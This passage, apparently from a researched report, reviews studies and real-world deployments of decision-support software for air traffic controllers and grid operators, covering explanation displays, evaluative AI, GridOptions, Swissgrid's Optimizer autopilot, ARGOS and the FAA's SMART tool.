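Westin and colleagues sensibly suggest that once controllers could see exactly how far apart the software planned to keep the aircraft, they could compare that distance with the margin they preferred. On this interpretation, those who preferred a similar distance tended to respond better, and the others tended to change the advice. The statistical support for this is modest. Seven measures, three displays and four groups of results allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The researchers report eleven significant results, not all in the expected direction.

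If the researchers' interpretation is right, falling acceptance can be a sign that an explanation is working, because the explanation helps people notice what they disagree with. But the disagreements in MAHALO were about preferred margins. The researchers did not deliberately include unsafe advice, so the study cannot show whether the same information would have helped controllers spot a dangerous proposal.

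### Evidence for and against several options

Miller argues that the recommendation is part of the problem, because people fixate on it. He proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the software gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leaves the choice open. A controller considering the right turn for A might see that it needs only one instruction and leaves 7.4 miles, but lengthens the route and brings A closer to a third aircraft. For a climb, the software might show that A could keep its heading but would climb slowly because it is heavy. The controller would still have to think of options and weigh them, and so would keep the practice that Bainbridge feared automation would take away.

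Two tests with simpler tasks had different results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that this approach improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary recommendations, though participants rejected good advice slightly more often. These improvements would be welcome in a control room, but participants were judging whether house prices were low, medium or high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 members of the public estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Some worked alone, and others received a recommendation, evidence, or both. The evaluative group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Kornowicz scored the estimates by averaging (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the estimated probability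 and *o* is 1 if the person did earn more and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help received | Average error score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

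The evaluative group had the worst average score, but chance could explain the differences between the groups' scores. The differences in time were more reliable. The evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to each estimate, with no measurable gain. A controller who responds to advice in about five seconds would notice that delay.

Many participants also made little use of the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened both sides every time. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people who had no help. Kornowicz sees this as a possible sign that people had left some of their thinking to the computer aid, although those with an aid could also write about the aid itself. In *From Evidence to Decision*, some evidence was on the screen from the start, which may partly explain its better result.

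People may like the idea of evaluative AI more than they use it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 whether they preferred an adviser who tells them the answer or one who comments on their own ideas, and only three chose the first. But evaluative AI, which works like the second adviser, takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations.

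Miller recommends the method for infrequent decisions with enough time to explore the options. That largely rules out urgent conflicts between aircraft, but the method suits planning the next day's grid layout, the kind of work TenneT's GridOptions tool supports. An operator could compare a plan that needs one switching action with another that leaves more spare capacity, and ask what would happen to each if the sun were stronger than forecast. None of these experiments tested grid operators, so the method is worth trying in grid planning but has not yet been shown to work there.

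### What controllers made of Hawk and Falcon

The most recent evidence from controllers comes from *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). Controllers were asked to think aloud while watching Hawk, a rule-based agent, and Falcon, a plan-searching agent, direct simulated traffic. Both agents failed NATS's trainee exam. When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen marked which others the agent treated as relevant. It also listed recent instructions and, for Falcon, showed the planned paths. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions from what it had already done.

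The markings helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, but the controllers pointed out that it was catching up at only 12 knots. At that rate, a 10-mile gap (an invented figure) would take 25 minutes to shrink to the 5-mile minimum, and the aircraft might well have left the sector by then. The controllers could see why Hawk was too cautious because it had marked which aircraft it considered relevant. They could not have worked this out from the instruction alone.

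The controllers were less successful in other cases, and could not understand why Hawk kept giving one aircraft headings when the aircraft could have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information, but one controller said "it is a lot to interpret". Hawk's simpler behaviour was generally easier to follow.

The controllers did not trust poor work just because it was well explained. They often judged that the agents fell short of professional standards, and one described a growing "negativity" after an agent repeatedly failed to act early. This is encouraging for safety, because the controllers used the extra information to criticise the agents, though it may disappoint developers hoping for acceptance.

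Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not count the errors the controllers found or compare sessions with and without the markings. The controllers only had to watch and comment, so they probably noticed more faults than they would have during a normal shift.

### A test that could settle the matter

The table shows which of the four outcomes the main experiments measured. "Understanding" includes answering questions about how the software works, which is related to predicting its next action but easier to test.

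| Experiment | Participants | Liking | Acceptance | Predicting or understanding | Catching errors or taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westin, replayed solutions | 16 controllers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Westin, two displays | 9 trainees | Yes | Yes | Self-rated | No |
| MAHALO | 32 controllers | Yes | Yes | Self-rated | No |
| Zou and Borst | 40 non-experts | Yes | No | Tested | No |
| Procter and colleagues | Controllers | Comments | No | Comments | Some errors noticed, no takeover |

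A better test would give controllers advice that is occasionally wrong. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which the AI failed in a predictable way, so the researchers could check whether people noticed the bad suggestions and whether they knew when to expect them. In a similar test for air traffic control, the software might misjudge climbing aircraft in strong winds.

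One group of controllers would work by hand. The others would receive advice alone, advice with a display of safe headings, or evidence on several options without a recommendation. All would first practise for several weeks, long enough to get used to software that is nearly always right. Researchers would record how often each group rejected good and faulty advice, so that they could distinguish better judgement from greater caution. In some of the faulty cases, the display should use the same wrong wind data as the advice, because real tools may also share data.

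The researchers would also pause the simulation now and then and ask the controllers what the software would do next. Later they would switch the software off without warning, in traffic that a controller who was in practice could handle alone. They would measure how long the controller took to give a sound instruction and whether any aircraft came too close to each other.

The controllers would then use their assigned tools for about six months and return for an exercise without any help. Instructors who did not know which group each person belonged to would grade it, much as they grade NATS trainees. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, raise the possibility that displays of constraints help people keep their expertise, or even gain some. Controllers might instead come to depend on the display and struggle without it.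 An exercise with the display switched off would show which happens.

Such a test would need a lot of people. Suppose controllers miss a surprising fault 30% of the time with advice alone and 15% with a good explanation. If each controller faces only one such fault, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 118

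controllers in each group. Four groups would need 472, well above the figure of 350 or so that NATS gave for its upper-airspace controllers at Swanwick. A more practical version would compare only advice alone with the most promising display for the surprise fault, and spread the 236 controllers over several centres.

The comparison with manual work matters most at six months. If controllers with explanations caught more faults but did worse than the manual group once the software was removed, the explanations would have reduced over-reliance without preventing the loss of skill. Control centres using explanations would still need the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended.

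## Decision tools in service in grid control rooms

Two European grid companies use decision software daily, but they divide the work between software and operators differently. At TenneT in the Netherlands, GridOptions shows operators several plans for rearranging the grid, and they choose one and carry it out. At Swissgrid in Switzerland, the Optimizer also began by advising operators, but it now activates balancing energy without their approval.

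### How GridOptions finds its plans

TenneT built GridOptions for the part of its 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks are causing congestion. Each evening, operators check the next day's forecast flows for congestion. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports that operators can wait about an hour for help at that stage. The tool covers nine substations and considers only one kind of remedial action, rearranging the connections inside a substation. A switch called a coupler normally joins a substation's busbars, and opening it splits the substation in two. The tool allows at most three open couplers at a time.

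The program first calculates the flows for every permitted layout, in every hour and after every listed failure, using a simplified method that ignores voltage. It then keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the longest unbroken stretch of the day. It picks the longest-lasting one, finds the hour that its picks cover least, and adds the longest-lasting layout available for that hour. The developers call this "Tetris selection" because it fills gaps in the day as a player fills gaps in the game.

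Next, the program combines these layouts into plans for the whole day and scores each plan, with lower scores being better. In an example with invented numbers, layout A loads the busiest line to 60% of its limit in the morning and 98% at noon, while changing to layout B would reduce the noon figure to 75%. If each percentage point adds 1 to the score and each change of layout adds *v*, keeping A all day scores 60 + 98 = 158, and changing to B scores 60 + 75 + *v* = 135 + *v*. Changing is better as long as *v* is below 23. The program draws weights like these at random many times and finds the lowest-scoring plans for each draw, so it produces some plans that suit cautious operators and others that suit operators who dislike switching.

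That produces far too many plans for anyone to read. The program groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, including the best on each criterion, which leaves 20 to 30 plans for a day. It then checks these with the full simulator that operators already use. The first version contained no machine learning, although TenneT describes the tool as artificial intelligence. The developers list machine learning as a way to speed it up later.

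Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. On one example day, a plan that switched two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step. Viebahn and colleagues say the plans also worked better than the ones operators usually consider, but give no figures for that comparison.

When TenneT first deployed the tool, it gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the tool tested against each new forecast. Running the full search every day could have kept operators waiting too long, and they would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening before daring to use one. Developers instead ran the full search separately on past days and updated the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. Operators probably miss the best plan for a particular day sometimes, but they know the listed plans well, which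 is very useful if the forecast turns out wrong and they have to change course quickly.

### From overview to switching action

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded operators using GridOptions and divided the process into 20 steps. The operator first chooses the day and the version of the data. An overview table then shows the default plan, with every coupler closed all day, and marks in yellow or red the hours when loading passes a warning level. The operator opens a second table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.

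The operator adds the alternative plans to the overview only after this. For each hour, the table shows the highest loading with everything in service, the highest loading after a failure, how many substations need switching and how many couplers are open. The operator picks a promising plan, checks its effect on individual lines, and opens a drawing of each substation to see which switches to change. Carrying out the plan is entirely up to the operator, who may have to arrange it with colleagues by telephone.

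With this sequence, operators work out what is wrong before they see any remedy, so they keep practising diagnosis but get less practice in inventing remedies. The developers describe GridOptions as a form of evaluative AI, but Miller's version of that idea starts from options the person is already considering. In the first version of GridOptions, the software generated all the options. The developers listed interactive calculations, which would let operators explore actions more freely, as a later extension.

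Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a plan used. This suggests they understood the plans, but the habit could cause them to miss a changed switch if a monthly update introduced a plan that otherwise looked familiar.

### What the 2025 evaluation measured

All eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, took part in the evaluation. Each worked through 11 sub-tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire on trust. Three later completed broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and workload.

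| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators' steps | 99 | 3 |

Four operators completed every sub-task without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a sub-task. Each sub-task had a known list of correct actions, so the score of 90 shows that operators can find their way around the tool, but it is little evidence of whether they choose good plans.

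The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence. The researchers picked two of the three operators because they had done very well on the sub-tasks, and added a third with poorer results as a check. A workload score of zero is believable for a few prepared tasks in a dedicated session, but not for a shift with a storm approaching. Viebahn and colleagues accept that a more stressful situation might give different results.

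No test included poor suggestions, so the evaluation cannot show how many of the tool's errors operators would catch. A trust score of 69 may be more appropriate than one of 95, since the operators had little experience of AI and were neutral about relying on it. But without faulty plans, nobody can tell whether operators would be cautious about the right ones. TenneT could test this fairly easily by adding a plan based on an outdated line limit to a training exercise and recording which operators notice the error.

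### How the Optimizer became an autopilot

Swissgrid has to correct any difference between electricity supply and demand in Switzerland. Secondary reserves respond automatically within five minutes but are expensive. Tertiary reserves are generally cheaper, but operators have to order them in advance. According to Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland*, suppliers get at least 2.5 minutes' notice and then have 10 minutes to reach full power. If operators can predict an imbalance, they can cover it with tertiary energy and keep the secondary reserves for unexpected ones. The Optimizer forecasts the imbalance and market prices and calculates how much tertiary energy to activate.

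Swissgrid reports that its operators hardly used the tool at first, partly because it took too much time. Operators who had done this work for decades asked, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" The company brought in interns to help in the control room, which raised usage until the automated version was ready.

The time problem is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Suppliers deliver balancing energy in quarter-hour blocks, of which there are 96 in a day. If an operator spent three minutes on each recommendation (an invented figure), that would take

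96 × 3 = 288 minutes,

or almost five hours a day. A GridOptions user who spends half an hour comparing plans does so once, in the evening. Advice that works well for one large decision a day can be useless for a hundred small ones.

Swissgrid has used the Optimizer since May 2024 and has run it as an autopilot since April 2025, as part of a changeover that lasted from January to May 2025. According to Swissgrid (2026), the software now activates the energy it selects, but only "up to a certain threshold". The company's descriptions of the tool do not give the threshold. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* still describes the tool as making recommendations, which may refer to decisions above the threshold.

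The claim that scepticism was overcome comes from Swissgrid's own articles promoting the project. Its managers also aimed to get the usage rate as high as possible. A high usage rate is useful for a pilot project, but it doesn't show that operators had learned to judge the software's advice. Once the software acts by itself, the usage rate rises regardless of what operators think of it.

### Why balancing was easier to automate than switching

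The Optimizer works with offers that are easy to rank, and its job is narrow. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes that job as deciding which balancing product suits the situation and when to activate it. The software can also compare its forecast with the actual imbalance every quarter of an hour, which gives developers nearly 3,000 results a month to learn from. A switching plan for one day, by contrast, produces one outcome, and nobody sees what the rejected plans would have done.

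The Optimizer's mistakes are also easier to correct than bad switching actions. Suppose it predicts a shortage of 200 megawatts and activates that much tertiary energy, but the real shortage is only 150. The secondary reserves automatically absorb the other 50 megawatts, and the error costs money. A bad switching action can overload a line or leave the grid unable to withstand the next failure, and the operator has to find a new remedy. But in extreme events, Swissgrid has sometimes had to use every available secondary offer, and a large forecasting error then would be much more serious.

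Switching also affects other companies. Toletti (2026), in *Innovative Ansätze für koordinierte Netzsicherungsrechnungen*, explains that Switzerland's high-voltage grid and the regional grids below it are connected at many points. When Swissgrid opens a coupler or adjusts a transformer, power may shift into a regional grid and cause congestion there, so the companies have to agree on such actions beforehand. Optimization tools increasingly help find remedies, but these still have to wait for the companies to agree, and Toletti writes that this coordination takes a lot of time and is not automated.

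### The savings, and what operators still know

Swissgrid credits the Optimizer with saving about 20 million euros in 2025. *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026), a report by the Swiss electricity regulator ElCom, allows a partial check. The cost of balancing energy fell from 240.6 million francs in 2024 to 177.3 million in 2025. Use of secondary energy fell from 339 to 259 gigawatt-hours, while use of tertiary energy rose from 772 to 902, the shift Swissgrid wanted.

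The change in volumes explains little of the drop in cost, however. Secondary energy cost an average of 0.330 francs per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and tertiary energy 0.167. At those prices, the 2025 volumes would have cost

259 × 0.330 + 902 × 0.167 ≈ 236 million francs,

only about 5 million less than the 2024 bill. Lower average prices account for the other 59 million or so. The Optimizer may have helped here too, by keeping Swissgrid away from the most expensive secondary offers. But a price cap on secondary energy took effect in March 2025, and ElCom found that it lowered the highest offers. The grid was also better balanced. ElCom's *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026) counts 40 quarter-hours in 2024 with an imbalance of more than 1,000 megawatts, and none in 2025. A saving of 20 million euros is plausible, but the regulator's figures cannot separate the Optimizer's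 share from these other causes.

There is much less evidence on operators' understanding. Swissgrid says that operators keep an overview by regularly checking the results, and that the autopilot has freed them for other tasks. None of its accounts reports a test of whether operators notice a bad forecast or could still choose the right reserves themselves after more than a year and a half of automation.

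The threshold makes that second ability more important. In 2025, half of the cost of balancing energy came from the largest imbalances, which occurred only about 7.5% of the time. If those are the cases above the threshold, the software makes the routine decisions and leaves operators the rare, expensive ones, which is the division of work that Bainbridge warned about. Because the secondary reserves limit the harm from most mistakes, Swissgrid could safely turn the autopilot off for an occasional quiet shift to give operators practice and compare their choices with the software's.

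### Switching tools at other grid companies

Other grid companies besides TenneT have switching software. NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, examined such tools in 2025 with the consultancy EY and two research organisations. *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025) describes NESO's own search for better grid layouts as "a wholly manual process" that relies on experienced engineers.

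The review counts 13 grid companies with tools that are "partially developed and operational", but it also says that current tools remain confined to test environments or limited control room support. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators, who don't use the software themselves. The reviewers interviewed nine grid companies and six suppliers and relied on published information for the rest. They found no tool that automatically and accurately handles overloads, voltage and stability together on a large scale, and no company whose tool was mature and fully connected to its other systems.

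The main attraction of these tools is that they could save money. NESO estimates that combinations of two or three switching actions, which are hard to find by hand, could save another 1 to 3% of the cost of balancing the British system. Its figure of £75 million a year is the top of that range, and 1% of the 2023/24 cost of £2,506 million would be about £25 million. University studies have suggested that switching could cut congestion costs by up to 50%, but with more simultaneous actions than an operator could carry out.

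These estimates support a case for investment, and NESO's review ends by recommending a ten-year programme. The findings that make this programme look harder are therefore the more convincing ones. Contrary to a common assumption, the operators interviewed were not apprehensive about AI if it helped them with their tasks.

### What American grid companies use in real time

In the large regional electricity markets in the United States, software has for years recalculated every few minutes what each power plant should produce, taking the limits of power lines into account. Operators supervise that process and step in when it falls short. Newer AI tools that would suggest switching or other actions to operators are still mostly in planning offices, pilots and research projects.

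PJM runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), names one AI tool already in use, HyperQ, which helps staff review applications from companies that want to connect new power plants. This is office work done long before a plant produces power. Khan lists planning repairs, improving forecasts and checking whether plants follow instructions among AI's possible uses, but rules out "autonomous operation of the grid".

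The California grid company CAISO has been piloting a generative AI tool that analyses data and operating procedures for planned outages, according to Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*. Faster paperwork would help operators, but the tool does not choose what to switch when a line is about to overload.

The US government is paying for research that comes closer to that decision. In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects, several of them on grid operation. In one, Siemens Energy and its partners are developing software that generates safe switching options and ranks them by risk, technical limits and the operator's preferences. According to the trade magazine POWER, operators would review every recommendation, the first phase will produce only a prototype, and nearly all the awards are for such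 early work.

NESO's review mentions one apparent exception, a supplier's tool in North America that advises on switching and has saved $100 million in congestion costs. The review doesn't name the grid company or give the period, so it is hard to judge the figure or tell whether operators use the tool themselves. Still, this is the best sign that switching advice already influences grid operation there.

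### Data, existing systems, time and maintenance

The GridOptions developers call day-ahead data "usually flawed" because nobody can forecast sunshine and demand exactly. They want to test each plan again on live measurements, so that operators can see whether it still works. Errors in the model of the grid are harder to spot. Most suppliers in NESO's review struggle to connect their tools to the control room's main system and build a separate copy of the network instead. If a crew takes a line out of service and nobody updates the copy, the tool may recommend a plan that routes power through that line, and nothing on the screen will distinguish it from a sound plan. Some switches also cannot be operated remotely, and GridOptions has to mark them so that an operator doesn't choose a plan that requires sending a crew.

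A separate tool also means another screen. The three TenneT operators who rated usability gave GridOptions high marks for almost everything, but only 3 or 4 out of 5 for integration. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes operators whose information is already spread over several systems. It also points out that such tools give operators advice and context but don't take in what the operators know. An operator who has just heard that a repair will finish late may have no way to enter that into the software.

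Speed remains a problem for decisions close to real time. NESO found that tools for very large grids take 2 to 15 minutes to search for a remedy when the search has a single goal and uses the simplified calculation. For a grid the size of Britain's, one full calculation, including voltage, takes about 18 times as long as a simplified one. If that ratio held for the whole search, a full search would take between 36 minutes and four and a half hours, too long for an operator with eight minutes to decide. Tools usually search with the simplified method instead and check only the best results in full. The simplified method is typically accurate to within 1 or 2%, but errors can reach about 25%, so the search may discard a good plan before the full check.

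Someone then has to keep the tool working as the grid changes. At TenneT, that includes revising the shortlist and reviewing it with the operators. NESO expects suppliers to charge £1 million to £5 million a year for a tool that deals only with overloads, and notes that labour makes up about 70% of the cost of comparable grid software. Tools that use machine learning may also need retraining when a company builds new lines or substations. A supplier can do much of this work, but the grid company still needs its own staff who can tell when the model is wrong, because control room operators see only the plan it produces, and a wrong plan will still look plausible to them.

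## Decision tools in service and on trial in air traffic control

Air traffic software so far plays a smaller part in the final decision than Swissgrid's autopilot does. Controllers use tools every day that predict conflicts between aircraft, but they work out the solutions themselves. Software that would issue the instruction itself is still a prototype. The newest tool that proposes actions, the American system SMART, works hours or days earlier and advises people other than controllers.

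### Conflict prediction in daily use

En-route centres in the United States have a tool much like Swanwick's iFACTS, called a conflict probe, that predicts conflicts about 20 minutes ahead. With either tool, the controller still decides whether a marked pair of aircraft needs action, when to act, which one to move and how.

The *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation that runs the Maastricht centre, likewise describes controllers' current aids as limited to detecting conflicts. Maastricht's LORD display goes a little further by showing which headings are safe, but it doesn't recommend one.

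Better prediction can let a sector take more traffic, because controllers spend less time looking for conflicts. Suppose each flight takes 90 seconds of a controller's attention, 30 of them spent on the search, and the controller can sustain 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) of such work in an hour. All these figures are invented. The sector can then take

2,700 / 90 = 30 flights an hour.

If the tool halves the search time, each flight takes 75 seconds and the sector can handle 36 flights an hour. If the tool fails, those 36 flights need 54 minutes of work an hour, nine more than the controller can sustain. So if the centre uses the saved time to accept more aircraft, even a tool that proposes nothing can make it harder for the controller to take over.

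A decision tool's effect on real capacity is difficult to isolate because control centres change several things at once. Maastricht handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, 2% more than the year before, with an average delay of 0.28 minutes per flight against a target of 0.31. EUROCONTROL (2026) credits stable staffing and good planning, but the centre also introduced a new airspace structure over the Netherlands and north-west Germany that year. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of these changes to any new software introduced at the same time. Metzger and Parasuraman's laboratory experiment is clearer evidence that a reliable conflict aid helps.

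Some tools do suggest actions to controllers. When delays build up at a busy airport, arrival-planning software works out which inbound flights will have to wait, and controllers further back along the route receive requests to slow them down. Maastricht handled 27,000 of these requests in 2025 for flights to Heathrow, Gatwick, Amsterdam and Paris, or about 74 a day. Carvell and colleagues' claim that existing tools never suggest actions is therefore too broad if it includes managing delays, but it holds up better for conflicts. A request to slow down saves fuel, and the controller still has to keep the slower aircraft clear of the others.

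### Maastricht's plan to avoid half-automation

The Maastricht centre wants to automate much more of the work, but not by adding one aid at a time. A study there in 2017 found that each step towards automation brought more problems. EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a set of slides from the centre, calls it a possible myth that automating people's tasks piece by piece leads to full automation.

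According to the slides, a centre that gradually automates more functions for all its traffic must pass through a period in which software makes most of the decisions and people mainly monitor it. Maastricht chose instead to automate one simple kind of traffic completely and then extend automation to other kinds. This is close to Norman's advice to avoid automation of intermediate intelligence. The centre's three goals were to automate the pre-tactical phase fully, give controllers software that proposes solutions in complex traffic and helps carry them out, and let software keep simple flights apart by itself.

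ARGOS, the system for the two tactical goals, grew out of an idea for software to handle the traffic between one and three in the morning. Night is a sensible time to start because there are only a few aircraft in the sector, so one controller could take over all of them if the software stopped. However, that controller would have had very little to do until then.

Daytime traffic at Maastricht is much less suitable. According to the 2019 slides, 80% of the centre's traffic is climbing or descending, and most of the losses of separation in NASA's 2010 test involved such aircraft. A climb can still be simple if no other aircraft are near, so the centre has been training a model to predict which flights controllers would consider simple. De Rooij's experiments suggest that this is difficult to predict.

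The sorting has to be very good, because a flight can become complex after the software has taken it. Maastricht's busiest day in 2025 had 5,831 flights. If software handled a third of them and 1% of those turned out to need a person (both shares are invented), then

5,831 × 1/3 × 0.01 ≈ 19

flights would come back to controllers that day. Each would go to somebody who had not been following it, quite possibly at a moment when the sector was already busy.

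### How ARGOS would choose

ARGOS tries to send each aircraft straight to the point where it leaves the centre's airspace. It lets aircraft climb as early as possible and descend as late as possible, because they burn less fuel at high altitude. Every plan must also keep aircraft apart by a margin that grows with the length of the prediction. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* gives the margins as 5 nautical miles at present, 6 miles for one minute ahead and 8 miles for eight minutes ahead. The 2019 slides gave the same present margin but only 5.5 and 6.5 miles for the two predictions, so the developers have become more cautious.

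The crossing aircraft A and B from the earlier example show the effect. After A turns, the two are closest about 4.7 minutes later. If the margin grows in a straight line between one minute and eight, ARGOS would require

6 + (4.7 − 1) × (8 − 6) / (8 − 1) ≈ 7.1 miles.

The proposed 15-degree turn leaves 7.4 miles and passes. The smallest acceptable turn is now about 14 degrees, compared with about 12 under the 2019 margins. The larger minimum adds little flying distance and protects against the kind of fault that assessors found in Hawk and Falcon.

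Hendrickx, who heads the development of air traffic management systems at the centre, says machine learning is used to make the predictions. Models estimate an aircraft's climb rate and speed from factors including its type, airline, airports and the temperature. ARGOS could send its instructions over a digital data link. Software on the ground would then compare, for example, the height ARGOS had sent with the height the pilots had selected, which the aircraft transmits automatically.

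Controllers would also be able to question the system. The 2019 version was meant to explain why an aircraft was on a heading instead of flying straight to its exit, why it had not started to climb, and what climb rate the plan assumed. The climb rate may be the most useful answer, because a controller who knows that the aircraft is heavy can see at once that the assumed rate is wrong, which even a good explanation of the heading would not reveal.

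According to the slides, controllers would know about and make every decision in complex traffic. With simple flights, they would be "barely in the loop". EUROCONTROL defends this by claiming that controllers already don't follow every aircraft all the time, and that ARGOS will be able to bring them back into the loop if necessary.

The first claim is true but proves less than it seems to. A controller who looks away from an aircraft today has usually given it its most recent instruction and knows roughly what it will do next, whereas an aircraft that the software has been directing for ten minutes could be doing something the controller never considered. The slides include no test of the second claim, and a conflict with a delegated flight surprised a Maastricht controller in the first Delft experiment.

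Maastricht at least seems aware that skills need practice. Hendrickx notes that work was boring during the COVID-19 pandemic and that the centre used high-intensity training to maintain competency. He also expects automation to free time for the simulator, but he lists "less stress but more traffic" among the benefits. If traffic grows to fill the time the software saves, less time will be left for training.

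### ARGOS in 2026

Hendrickx's 2019 slides show version 2.19 of an ARGOS prototype and sketch a control room, dated 12 December 2028, that handles basic and complex situations separately. EUROCONTROL's factsheet still describes ARGOS in the future tense. In a January 2026 announcement, the Maastricht centre mentioned automation only as a technology it was keen to explore. It also said it planned to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, so it evidently does not expect software to replace controllers soon. As of early December 2026, two years before the date in the slides, there appears to be no public report of ARGOS controlling real aircraft.

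Tools elsewhere in Europe that propose solutions to conflicts are at a similar stage. Unmanned Airspace describes a three-day simulator trial at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, in which eight controllers with more than ten years of experience used an Airbus tool that detects and resolves conflicts. NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026) reports on a European working group in which control organisations share prototyping tools and compare ways of testing automation before deployment. These accounts support Carvell and colleagues' narrower point that nobody has yet automated the controller's own decisions about conflicts.

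### SMART and the people it advises

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) in the airspace around Washington on 21 September 2026. Its users are traffic managers, who balance the flow of flights between airports and regions but do not keep individual aircraft apart.

SMART alone costs less than the $875 million usually given as its price. That figure is the approximate value of a 12-year contract that the FAA awarded in June to the software company Air Space Intelligence. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the contract also covers a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow system.

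The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. If it predicts that a storm will close a busy route, for example, it might suggest sending some flights around the north side and holding a few others at the gate for ten minutes. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the local control facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers continue to separate the aircraft.

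The FAA says SMART finds "potential conflicts", which appears to mean clashes between plans, such as more arrivals than an airport can handle. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool looks hours, days or even weeks ahead, much too far to predict whether two particular aircraft will pass 4 miles apart. It also reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

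The FAA's case for the tool depends on that extra time. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* argues that airlines and the agency now plan with different data, so they may not discover a problem until the aircraft is at the gate or already in the air. By then the remaining choices are usually worse. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports an example that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress, in which a storm moved faster than the agency's weather picture showed and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. Bedford said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route them around the storm. His claim is plausible, but one storm chosen afterwards doesn't show how often the forecasts would have been right.

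### The dispute over SMART

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system" (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, replied that the system does not automate air traffic control and that a human traffic manager makes every decision. By early October, Beyer had spoken to Bedford in what he called "a good conversation" that eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

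The controllers' union, NATCA, was more restrained. It said in WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. The union did not predict harm, but controllers are well placed to notice if a new pattern of traffic is hard to handle, and the FAA apparently went ahead without their union's help in looking for such effects.

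On 9 October more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. Four days later, House Democrats requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. They worried, among other things, that SMART might invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions. Controllers don't receive SMART's recommendations directly, so it could interfere only through the routes and schedules that managers accept.

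The FAA nevertheless extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Two dozen House Democrats called this a "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" in a letter quoted in CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They also asked how air traffic control would keep working if SMART failed, and cited reports that the agency might have retaliated against employees who raised concerns. Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

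At a hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and that aviation companies had asked to try it on routes outside the capital. Asked which benchmarks had shown that it was ready to expand, he named none, but said that it runs separately from the systems controllers use and that a safety officer was part of the team. The separation is a good reason to think that a software fault would not directly cause a collision, but it is not evidence that SMART's recommendations are good, which a benchmark would test.

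### What the first results show

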